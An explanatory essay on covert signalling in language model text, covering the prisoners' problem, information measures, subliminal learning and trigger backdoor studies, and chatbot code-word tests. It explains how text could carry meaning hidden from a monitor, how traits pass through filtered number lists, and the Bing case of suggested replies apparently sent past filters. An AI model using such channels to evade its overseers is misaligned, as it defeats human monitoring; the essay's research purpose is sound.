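# Covert signalling through small cues in language model text, and how to detect it

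## The setting: a sender, a receiver and someone else who reads the text

Covert signalling means conveying a meaning through a feature of a message that part of the audience will overlook or misread. The feature can be as small as a choice of word, an emoji or a missing greeting. In an ancient example from Ross Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, a message under the wax of a writing tablet warned the Greeks of Xerxes' intentions. Researchers now ask whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also signal covertly, and whether people do so when they write to them.

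The question matters because developers check on these systems partly by reading what they write, and a text with one meaning for the checker and another for its intended reader would defeat that check. It is also easy to get wrong, since any long text has many odd small features and most of them mean nothing. A *cue* is any small feature of a text from which a reader could learn something, whether or not anyone put it there for that purpose.

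### The prisoners' problem

The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the standard setting in 1983. Two accomplices in a crime sit in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters, and the warden passes a letter only if he can read all of it and finds it harmless. A letter in cipher would give the prisoners away at once, so they need one that the warden will approve but from which the other prisoner can learn something more.

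Simmons had a real case in mind, which he recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). In 1978, the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message needed a digital signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. The problem was that a signature can carry other information besides proof of origin.

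*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the mechanism with a simple example. Suppose that every message has two valid ciphers, and that both decode to the same message. The inspecting party decodes whichever one arrives, finds the message it expected, and correctly concludes that the message hides nothing. The receiver also checks which of the two ciphers arrived, and so learns one extra bit of information. Simmons found that a practical signature scheme of the time wasted a third of the transmission, which left room for a hidden message as long as the open one.

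*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) still uses this story to introduce steganography, which is hiding a message in innocent-looking material so that its presence goes unnoticed. The story has three roles. The *sender* produces the text, the *receiver* is meant to read the hidden meaning, and the *observer* reads the same text but is not meant to find that meaning. The observer is also called a warden, steganalyzer, monitor or auditor. Anderson distinguishes a passive observer, who only reads the text and raises the alarm, from an active one, who also alters the text before it reaches the receiver.

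Language models can fill any of the three roles. One model may write to another while a monitoring program reads the exchange, or a user may send a cue to a model while the company that runs it reads the conversation. A single model can be both sender and receiver, because the text it produces early on becomes part of its later input.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, called the *context*, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*, and adds it to the context. The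 model then computes new probabilities. If the program drew "all", the probability of "the" is now 0.77. These steps repeat until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the text. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the program draws less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable one.

The context usually holds more than the user's question. It opens with a system prompt, standing instructions that can run to thousands of tokens and that the user does not normally see. Many phrases that puzzle a reader are there simply because the model was following an instruction the reader never saw.

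Developers also train current models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model produces this text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, as ordinary tokens in the same loop, and its answer depends on them as it does on the rest of the context.

At many steps of the loop, more than one token would serve equally well, and the choice among them can carry a cue. The choice can also vary without carrying one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. The company's staff gave one of the Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where every answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with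 "New York City".

The difference came from the load on the server. The number of requests it processed together changed the order in which it added certain numbers, and therefore how the results were rounded. Occasionally this changed which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model chose. When Thinking Machines removed the dependence on load, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone comparing one of the eight answers with one of the other 992 might well have suspected that "New York City" carried a hidden message.

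### Bits and mutual information

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Suppose the prisoners agree that a sentence with an even number of words means "tonight" and an odd number means "not tonight". "The soup was cold" has four words and "The soup was cold again" has five. The warden reads a complaint about soup either way, and the receiver gets one bit. If the sender can choose freely among four sentences that all amount to "I am well", the choice carries two bits, because picking one of four options takes two yes-or-no choices. In general, a free choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits.

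An omission can also carry information. If the receiver thought the letter equally likely to open with or without a greeting, a missing greeting carries one bit. The amount depends on what the receiver expected, so a missing greeting carries no information if the receiver already knew that the sender never writes one.

When the options are not equally likely, the average information in the choice is its *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. The choice among the four words that could follow "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of about 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely options. The choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", split 992 to 8, has an entropy of only 0.07 bits.

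Entropy sets a ceiling on what a cue could carry. What a reader learns from it is a separate quantity, the *mutual information* between the cue C and the message M:

I(M;C) = H(M) − H(M|C)

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the message before seeing the cue minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the prisoner always follows the word-count code, the cue removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 0 if the prisoner ignores word counts, although any single letter might look the same in both cases. If the prisoner gets the code right three times out of four, the receiver is left with 0.81 bits of uncertainty and has learned only 0.19 bits. Both the receiver and the observer need many texts to establish a cue that weak.

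Mutual information also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose the prisoners tossed a coin before their arrest and agreed that heads would swap the two meanings. A single word count now gives 0 bits to the warden, who never saw the coin, but still gives 1 bit to the receiver. The formal theory of steganography covers how far a sender can exploit this advantage.

One measure of the room a language model leaves for cues is its branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. This is another way to express entropy, so a branching factor of 4 corresponds to 2 bits per token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared the branching factor of raw models, which have only learned to predict text, with that of versions that had gone through alignment tuning, the further training that makes a model a helpful and well-behaved assistant.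 The tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to about 0.26. The branching factor usually dropped further as the text went on, though unexpected material in the context could raise it again.

So an assistant has much less freedom of wording than its vocabulary would suggest, and a feature that appears in nearly every answer is often just the only likely continuation. Even so, a hundred tokens with a branching factor of 1.2 throughout would have about 26 bits of entropy, enough to pick out one message from about 80 million. A sender who must keep the text's open meaning fixed has less capacity than this, because the branching factor also counts plausible tokens that would change that meaning. Yang and colleagues did their main tests on the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, which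 are now old, so the figures are only a rough guide to current systems.

### Four constraints that make short cues attractive

A sender has little reason to use short cues unless something makes it hard to speak plainly, and it matters what that obstacle is.

A sender may be constrained by a rule against saying a particular thing. In the United States, an internet provider can receive a national security letter, a demand for information that comes with a gag order. *What is a warrant canary?*, an explainer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes how providers responded up to 2014. A provider states in every half-yearly report that it has received no such letters. When one arrives, the provider drops the sentence, and readers can infer why. Providers were also officially allowed to report the number of letters in bands that began at zero, such as 0–999. A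 provider with no letters did not have to use a band, so using one implied at least one letter. The government can make the same inferences as other readers, but the rule restricts only what the provider may say, not what others may work out.

A filter that removes or rewrites text creates a different problem, because the cue has to survive the edit. American postal censors in the Second World War deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail and rephrased telegrams. Anderson tells of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The edit kept the plain meaning, but the reply strongly suggests that the original choice of word had a second purpose, which the edit defeated.

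Sometimes a sender has no opponent and uses cues only because a full message would be too long for the format or too expensive. Where the caller pays the whole charge for a mobile call, people ring and hang up before anyone answers. Scientific American's *Rules of beeping* explains that the other phone shows who rang, and the caller hopes for a call back. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported studies that put such calls at between 20% and more than 30% of all calls in Africa. Language models often have to answer in tight formats too. One prompt in Jurafsky and Martin requires the answer to include "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe". A reply containing only one of these phrases carries at most 1.58 bits, so the model has to leave out any reservation or signal it some other way.

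The remaining constraint is that someone who reads the text must not understand the message. Connected Learning Alliance's *Social Steganography* (2010) describes a teenager named Carmen who had just broken up with her boyfriend. She wanted her friends to know how she felt without alarming her mother, who read her Facebook page, so she posted lines from Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Her mother wrote that Carmen seemed happy. Her closest friends knew that the characters in the film sing the song when they are about to be killed, and they got in touch at once. Unlike the provider's missing sentence, this cue works only as long as the observer misreads it.

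A language model can simultaneously face a system prompt that forbids a topic, a filter on its output, a program that accepts only a fixed format, and a monitor that reads everything. These constraints give a covert cue a possible use, but they aren't evidence that one is present. Finding that a cue is informative doesn't help much either. The eight answers with "New York City" in principle held a trace of information about how busy the server was, though nobody had put it there. Carmen chose her lyric for its effect, but her friends would have learned nothing from it if they hadn't known the film. An odd word in a model's output therefore raises two separate questions, whether it carries information and whether it is there in order to carry it.

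## Cue, signal and habit

Biologists distinguish signals from cues. An injured deer limps, and a wolf can learn from the limp that the deer will be easy prey. A tiger scratches a tree trunk as high as it can reach, and other tigers can learn from the scratches that a large animal holds the territory. John Maynard Smith and David Harper's *Animal Signals* (2003), quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receiver's response evolved too. The scratches are a signal by this definition. The limp is only a cue, because deer did not evolve to limp for its effect on wolves, though wolves may have evolved to notice it.

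Communication therefore needs an action and a reaction that are each adapted to the other. In *The evolution of communication*, Scott-Phillips calls an interaction a cue if only the reaction is adapted in this way, and coercion if only the action is, as when one animal shoves another aside. Two matching behaviours are unlikely to appear at once, so he predicts that communication emerges only where cues or coercion came first. If the same holds for language models, a signal could start as a habit of wording that has no purpose. A reader learns something from the habit and responds, and if the response brings the writer some reward, the wording then persists because of that response.

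### Four conditions

For a feature of a text, these distinctions come down to four conditions:

- *Information*: the feature varies with something the reader cannot see directly, such as an instruction or a trait of the writer. Its mutual information with that hidden state is above zero.
- *Use*: some receiver can learn from the feature or act on it.
- *Cause*: the sender produces the feature because a receiver uses it.
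- *Recognition*: the sender intends the receiver to recognise what the sender is trying to do.

A cue must meet the conditions of information and use, and a *signal* must also meet the condition of cause. The recognition condition comes from Paul Grice's account of what it takes to mean something by an utterance, which requires more of the sender than signalling does.

A *habit* is a feature that recurs because of training, sampling or copying from earlier text, not because it affects a receiver. Habits can still be informative, as the Qwen3 model's occasional "New York City" was. High mutual information can therefore show that a feature is a cue, but not that it is a signal.

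### How reward alone can produce a signal

The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) how an arbitrary feature can acquire meaning. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the simplest version of Lewis's game. The world is in one of two equally likely states, s₀ or s₁. The sender sees the state and sends one of two messages, m₀ or m₁. The receiver sees only the message and chooses one of two acts, a₀ or a₁. Both players get a reward of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise.

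The players win every time under either of two arrangements. In one, m₀ stands for s₀ and m₁ for s₁, and in the other, m₀ stands for s₁ and m₁ for s₀. The arrangement in use is a *convention* because the two are equally good and each player keeps to it expecting the other to do the same.

Lewis's players reason about each other, but players can also learn to signal without doing so. Suppose the sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has one for each message. Every urn starts with one ball for each option. The players draw a ball from the relevant urn, choose the option it represents and put the ball back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. At first they succeed half the time. After one success with s₀, m₀ and a₀, the sender picks m₀ in state s₀ with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers m₀ with a₀ with the same probability. The next time the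 state is s₀, their chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61. As play continues, the pair settles into one of the two arrangements, and each message then carries one bit.

The messages meet the cause condition even though urns have no intentions. The sender favours m₀ in state s₀ because the receiver's earlier responses to m₀ earned rewards. The Open Encyclopedia makes a similar point about animals: learning and social transmission are also forms of selection, so Maynard Smith and Harper's definition could extend to signals an individual has learned. Players without practice rounds would need another way to pick an arrangement, such as a focal point (a choice that stands out to both).

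### What Grice's account adds

Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles, and three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. The rings can mean this even if the conductor is mistaken, but if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles. One can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but the spots do not mean "he has measles".

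Grice held that for an act to have the kind of meaning the bell has, the person must intend the audience to form a belief, intend them to recognise that intention, and intend this recognition to be part of their reason for the belief. A man who leaves broken china where his wife will see it wants her to learn that it is broken, and he may not mind her knowing that he wants this. But he has not told her anything, because she would draw the same conclusion if he had left it there by accident. The bell meets Grice's conditions, because three rings are no reason to think that a bus is full unless the conductor is trying to say so.

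Carmen met Grice's conditions with her friends but not with her mother, because her friends worked out how she felt by recognising what she was doing with the song lyric. The sender of a covert signal can thus convey speaker's meaning to the receiver while deceiving the observer.

An utterance can have meaning in Grice's sense without carrying information. If one of Simmons's prisoners writes the code for "tonight" in every letter, whatever his plans, he means "tonight" each time, but the other prisoner learns nothing from it. Grice was concerned with single utterances, whereas information depends on a pattern across many texts.

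### "Because" and "intends" in a trained model

Language models do not evolve, and nobody has settled whether they have intentions the way people do. But "because" can still refer to three things researchers can look for.

Training may have selected the cue by rewarding the model for the outcome of what it wrote. If a phrase led a grader or a partner model to respond in a way that raised the reward, training made the phrase more likely, much as a success adds balls to the urns. A model can also learn a phrase as a habit from human text. For example, a model that ends letters with "Kind regards" copies a phrase that people use for its effect on readers, but the phrase is a habit in the model because no reader's response to the model shaped its use.

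A goal in the context may also cause the cue. The prompt may ask the model to convey a fact to a second model, or the model may have set itself such a goal earlier in the text. The cue should then disappear when the goal is removed.

The model may also write in its reasoning trace that it plans to use a certain word so that its partner will notice. If the plan depends on the partner understanding why the word is there, it comes close to what Grice required. But the plan is also text that the model generated, and the model might have used the word without it. The plan influenced the choice of word only if changing the plan would change the word.

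One might object that talk of intention is unnecessary here. The weights and the context fix the probability of every token, so someone who knew both could predict the cue without asking what it was for. Biologists have studied signals successfully without such talk. According to the Open Encyclopedia, the evolutionary wording in Maynard Smith and Harper's definition avoids crediting animals with deliberation without evidence. And someone who only needs to know whether a text leaks a secret needs only the mutual information between the two.

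I think the objection fails for anyone who wants to know what the model will do next, because habit, reward and intention lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose a model ends its requests to a second model with an unusual word, and the second model grants such requests more often. An experimenter replaces the second model with one that ignores the word, and tells the first model so. If the word is a habit, the first model should keep using it. If reward during training selected the word, the first model may also keep using it, because its weights haven't changed. If the first model was using the word to pursue a goal, it should drop the word at once and perhaps try something else.

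Telling a habit from a word learned through reward requires more training. Removing the reward may not be enough, because in the urn game a round without reward adds no balls and leaves the players' odds unchanged. A better test is to repeat the original training with a receiver that ignores the word. A habit should arise again, but a word learned because the receiver responded to it should return only by chance.

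A sender with an intention in Grice's sense relies on the receiver recognising that intention. We would therefore also expect it to choose a plainer cue, or explain itself, when it learns that the receiver would not understand why the word is there. A sender that only wants an effect has no reason to care whether the receiver understands this.

These tests can mislead because reward may have taught the model to use the word only with a responsive partner. This habit looks like the pursuit of a goal until the model meets a kind of partner that never occurred in training. The distinction between habit and goal still matters in practice, because a filter that deletes the word will stop a habit, but a sender with a goal may switch to another word.

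### Emoji, watermarks, triggers and private words

Suppose a model closes every reply with the same smiling emoji. The emoji has zero entropy, so a reader who knows the model learns nothing from it. If training favoured the emoji because human raters preferred friendly replies, the model would produce it because of its effect on readers. That would make it more than a habit, but still not a signal, because it doesn't vary with anything. The emoji can become informative if it is sometimes missing, or if the reader doesn't know which model wrote the text and other models seldom use it. Whether a feature is informative depends on what the reader is trying to find out.

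A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's output so that a detector can later identify the text as machine-made. In one common design, the sampling program uses a secret key to favour some tokens, and a detector with the key counts how many of them occur. The watermark is a signal from the company rather than the model, because the model computes its probabilities as usual and the program then adjusts them. Detecting it doesn't require recognising anyone's intention.

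A model trained to respond to a *trigger*, a word or phrase that sets off a behaviour, is the receiver. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained models to answer in French when the user's prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The models answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with the female names used in training and on none of the prompts with male names or no names. A user who introduces herself as Anna and gets an answer in French has supplied a cue. Training shaped the model's response to her name, but she did not write her name to get that response. If the person who planted the rule types "Anna" to get French, the name is a signal. The two messages may be identical, so the text alone cannot show whether the name is a cue or a signal.

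A word can also drift into a private sense, which may explain the strange words researchers have found in reasoning traces. If the word helped later steps reach the right answer, and training rewarded that answer, it is a signal from the model to itself. If the model repeats the word only because it already occurs in the context, it is a habit. A word could also start as a habit and become a signal, as Scott-Phillips's account would suggest.

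### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through text that seems to contain no message. They gave a *teacher* model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. Then they *fine-tuned* a *student* model on the rest, that is, they trained it further on this small set of examples. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw any instruction about owls. When they asked for its favourite animal, it tended to say the owl.

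Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students also picked up harmful traits. Those trained on number sequences from teachers that gave malicious answers became more likely to give dangerous answers, although the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at distinguishing those linked to different traits.

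The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. Some students learned by full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and others by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can take. The fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and the rank-1 student did so 87% of the time. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) reports a rate of about 1% for an untrained model.

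Subliminal learning does not require LoRA, though this sensitivity led to a dispute over whether it does. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and absent under full fine-tuning. But it used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, at every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best, and with 500,000 sequences full fine-tuning also transferred it strongly.

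Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. In one test, they used Qwen's default system prompt while fine-tuning a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals under the same system prompt, but in 12.9% under an empty one, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

As for how numbers can carry a love of owls, Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed that a model ties certain number tokens to the word "owl", so that making one more probable also makes the other more probable. Later work found that transfer persisted when training used only other tokens. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute most of the effect to a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activations. They computed it as

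v = average over x of [h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

where x is a number prompt and h is the model's activation. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations but left the trait prompt in place, students picked up almost nothing. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, students did acquire the trait. The same vector shifts both the teacher's taste in animals and its choice of numbers. A student that learns to imitate the numbers learns a similar vector, and the taste comes with it.

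This also explains why the effect is largely limited to related models, since a different model represents the same trait with a different direction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this limit with a skill, by training a Qwen teacher to count letters and then fine-tuning students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. A student from another base model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student whose teacher had not been trained to count. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. The limit may not be absolute, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

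A model can pass on even a conditional rule through number sequences. The teachers that used French to answer prompts with female names wrote such sequences, and students trained on them used French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for no other prompts. Those students were trained on the teachers' probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the chosen tokens. A student trained only on the chosen tokens needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate of French on prompts with female names reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

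The numbers in these experiments vary with the teacher's trait, so they meet the information condition. They also meet the use condition, although the student uses them by training on them rather than by understanding them. An observer who only samples the student's answers can miss the effect for a while. In one run in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the probability of "cat" rose steadily while the share of sampled answers that were "cat" stayed near zero for a thousand steps.

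The numbers don't meet the cause condition, because Cloud's teacher would have written the same ones if nobody had ever trained a student on them. By the definitions here they are a cue, like the deer's limp, although the full title of Cloud and colleagues' paper includes the phrase "hidden signals". Grice's test gives a similar answer. The numbers don't mean "owls are best", though the fact that they follow a certain pattern may mean that the teacher loves owls.

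In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They calculated how training on each number in lists of uniformly random numbers would affect a small Llama model's choice of favourite animal. They then fine-tuned the model on the lists but skipped the 27% of numbers that pushed it furthest away from "elephant". The share of answers naming the elephant rose from 0.17 to 0.80, whereas skipping numbers at random made almost no difference. This preliminary result shows that training on numbers can instil a preference for elephants even if nothing with that preference generated them. But Long and Paulo chose the omissions for their effect on the student, so by the cause condition the omissions are a signal and the two researchers are its senders. The result therefore doesn't show that a trait can arrive without a sender. A model that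 selected its own numbers to shape a student would be signalling in the same way.

| Case | Information | Use | Cause | Recognition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen's song lyric | Yes, about her mood | Yes, by her friends | Yes | Yes, by her friends only | Signal with speaker's meaning |
| Emoji that closes every reply | No, if the reader knows the model | No | Only if training rewarded its effect on readers | No | Habit, or a rewarded ornament |
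| Watermark | Yes, about the text's origin | Yes, by a detector with the key | Yes, the company adds it for the detector | No | Signal from the company |
| Trigger name, ordinary user | Yes, about the user | Yes, by the trained model | No | No | Cue |
| Trigger name, user who planted the rule | Yes, about the answer the user wants | Yes, by the trained model | Yes | No | Signal from the user |
| Drifted word that earned reward by helping later steps | Yes, about the state of the reasoning | Yes, by the same model | Yes, through reward | Not needed | Signal from the model to itself |
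| Drifted word that the model only copies | Possibly | Possibly | No | No | Habit, and possibly a cue |
| Numbers from an owl-loving teacher | Yes, about the teacher's trait | Yes, through training, mostly in related models | No | No | Cue |
| Random numbers with chosen omissions | Yes, about the target animal | Yes, through training | Yes, the researchers chose them for their effect | No | Signal from the researchers |

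## Code words and other short cues used under constraint

The numbers from the owl-loving teacher carried information, although the teacher did not write them for anyone. When a user proposes a code word to a chatbot, the doubt is usually about whether the word carries information. Suppose a user writes "If you are not allowed to answer, say *lantern*" and then asks whether the model wants to be free. If the model replies "lantern", it has plainly written the word for the user, but it is much less clear that the word tells the user anything.

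People invent codes that work under constraint. The New Daily (2023) describes how TikTok users under strict content rules talked about intimacy and relationships as if they were talking about mascara. Videos with the trend's hashtag drew more than 164.8 million views within months. These users had something to say before they had a code for it, whereas with a chatbot, the user supplies the word, its meaning and the idea that the model is holding something back.

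### Why a model says the word

The simplest reason for a model to say a code word is that the user told it to. Alignment tuning trains a model to follow instructions, and "say *lantern* if you are not allowed to answer" is an instruction with a vague condition. Developers often restrict how a model discusses its own feelings, so the model can treat the condition as met even if it is not withholding another answer. Even a truthful "lantern" would show only that a rule exists, not that the model would otherwise have said "yes, I want to be free".

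A model also tends to continue a story its context has started. In fiction, when a visitor slips a prisoner a code, the prisoner normally uses it. *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (The News International, 2026) reports a milder example, in which users told ChatGPT they were about to delete the app and it replied with farewells based on the dates, events and shared habits it had stored about them. One mentioned "roughly 900 instances" of the word "CHAT" in the user's history. A farewell is the obvious reply to someone who says they are leaving, though some viewers took the trend literally.

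The model may make up secrets to suit the story. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #1*, collected conversations with Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to Bing. When a New York Times reporter tried to get the names of low-level employees on the project, Sydney gave him Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee. Alice, Bob and Carol are stock names in cryptography textbooks. Another user convinced Sydney that the user was also Bing. Sydney then said that it ranked 23rd on a leaderboard of Bing chatbots and really wanted to earn the "Legendary" badge. If either user had offered a code word first, they might have mistaken the reply for a leak.

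Microsoft admitted in a blog post, quoted by Fortune (2023), that the model also at times reflects the tone in which people ask it for responses. A user's forum post, *Prompting AI To Admit Consciousness and More Capabilities*, gives a stronger example. ChatGPT had already written several paragraphs about its desires and its "recognition" of its own consciousness when the user asked, "So you accept you have free will?" It replied that it "must now accept" this, a conclusion that followed from its own earlier text.

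Loaded questions can also draw much the same answer for different people. The Daily Dot looked at a viral video in which ChatGPT explained how it would destroy young minds if it were the devil. Months earlier, a writer had asked it how it would keep people from reaching their potential. Parts of the two responses were very similar, and both included distraction, low self-worth and instant gratification. The Daily Dot attributed this to the model remixing the fears of the people who asked.

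These tendencies make the code word likely even when the model has no suppressed answer, so seeing it should change a user's mind very little. Take some invented numbers. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a suppressed "yes". A model that has one says the code word 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't says it 80% of the time. After seeing the word, the user should put the chance at

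(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

or 11%.

### When a restriction does hide an answer

Restrictions sometimes suppress an answer that the model would otherwise give, and a code could in principle bring it out. In late 2024, certain names made ChatGPT stop with an error, including that of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he co-founded, quotes him as saying that a question with his name as the answer turned the chatbot from a "loquacious companion" into something like a Windows error screen. 404 Media got the same error for "David Mayer" and for Jonathan Turley, another law professor, who had written that ChatGPT defamed him. Typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt was enough to cause the error.

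ChatGPT could presumably have said who Zittrain was, so it had an answer that a code might have recovered. But the block behaved like a separate program that matched names. If so, the model may have had no way of knowing that the block existed, and a code for reporting its restrictions would have been useless.

Training can also teach a model to withhold an answer it knows. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that Chinese companies train to censor political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often refused or stated falsehoods. They occasionally answered correctly, so they had the knowledge. The 90 test questions came from the 100, out of 960, that one of the models had answered least accurately, so the error rates are not representative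 of these topics in general.

When the researchers also asked the models to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did so nearly as well as an uncensored model. A true-or-false verdict is as short as a code word, yet here it revealed information missing from the full answer. The researchers could establish this because they had compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

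Nobody has a list of facts like that for a model's feelings. Futurism reports that when researchers at the AI company AE Studio turned down features tied to deception and role-play inside a model, it became far more likely to claim that it was conscious. This is probably the best evidence that a chatbot's usual "no" isn't sincere. But turning down a feature can alter a model's answers in many ways, and a model less inclined to role-play may still describe itself inaccurately. In Scientific American, the director of the Center for the Future Mind argues that chatbots' claims of consciousness aren't evidence either way. If so, the same should hold for a code word that stands for such a claim.

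A suppressed answer also need not express the model's own view. Mowshowitz recounts how Sydney wrote the New York Times reporter a list of destructive acts, which then vanished and was replaced by a message saying it did not know how to discuss the topic. A filter had clearly removed the list. But the reporter had asked about the dark wishes of Sydney's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, so the list was a fitting answer whether or not the model had any such wishes.

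### Reversing the code

A user can test what determines a model's use of a code word by reversing the word's meaning. In a hypothetical example, the user asks ten loaded yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you resent your rules?", each in a new conversation so that earlier replies cannot influence later ones. In the first round, "lantern" means "my suppressed answer is yes". The user then repeats the same questions with "lantern" meaning "my suppressed answer is no".

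Suppose the word appears in 8 of the 10 replies in each round. If the model had a fixed hidden answer to every question and used the code correctly, each question could produce the word in only one round, and the two totals could add up to at most 10. They add up to 16, so at least six questions produced the word in both rounds, signalling a suppressed "yes" in one and a suppressed "no" in the other. For those questions, the word depended on the tone of the question or the offer of a code, not on a fixed hidden answer.

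Equal totals don't always mean this. If the hidden answer is "yes" to five questions and "no" to the other five, a model that uses the code perfectly will say the word five times in each round. The user therefore has to compare the rounds question by question. Because sampling is random, it is also worth asking each question many times under each code and calculating

d = P(word | "yes" code) − P(word | "no" code)

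The value of d is near +1 for a fixed hidden "yes", near −1 for a fixed hidden "no", and near 0 if the meaning of the code makes no difference. A significance test can show whether a small difference is more than chance.

Some further controls help to show what the word does follow. A negated question, such as "Are you free of resentment towards your rules?", keeps the subject and the loaded tone but swaps "yes" and "no". A plain factual question, such as whether Paris is in France, gives the model nothing to suppress. An irrelevant code, such as "say *lantern* if my question contains a spelling mistake", keeps the word but removes the secret. Here are invented results for three imaginary models, as the number of replies out of 10 that contain the word:

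| Round | Model that follows a loaded tone | Model that plays along with any secret code | Model that reports fixed hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded questions, word means suppressed "yes" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Loaded questions, word means suppressed "no" | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Negated questions, word means suppressed "yes" | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain factual questions, word means suppressed "yes" | 0 | 8 | 0 |
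| Loaded questions without mistakes, word means a spelling mistake | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A screenshot of a chatbot saying a code word shows at most the first row, where the three models are identical.

Even the results in the last column would not prove that the model has a hidden view, because a model playing a captive AI can consistently signal resentment of its rules under both versions of the code. Reversing the code rules out only tone and simple compliance as explanations. Researchers could first test the code on the censored topics, where Casademunt and colleagues have facts to check it against. If the code word did not track the truth there, it should not be trusted on feelings. If it did, researchers would still have to assume that a code that works for historical facts also works for resentment.

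### Bing's suggested replies

The best-known case of a model apparently bypassing a restriction without being asked also comes from Bing. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that around 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited users to 50 messages a day and 5 per conversation and added aggressive filters. Bing displayed three suggested replies below the chatbot's answers, which the user could click instead of typing. A forum post called *Bing finding ways to bypass Microsoft’s filters without being asked* pointed to a screenshot from Reddit in which the three suggestions together formed a message from Bing to the user. The poster found this striking because the user had not asked for it and the message sounded desperate, but acknowledged that it might be a fluke or a fake.

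If the model put its message there because the filter had blocked the normal route, the suggestions were a signal sent past an observer. But an ordinary software fault could produce the same screen. Mowshowitz suggested an off-by-one error, a common programming mistake that puts an item one place away from where it belongs, and rejected the idea that Bing was hacking its way round the restrictions. Or the model that wrote the suggestions may have continued the conversation in the wrong voice. It could also have learned from human text that people whose messages are blocked look for another outlet, and reproduced that pattern without any plan to reach the user.

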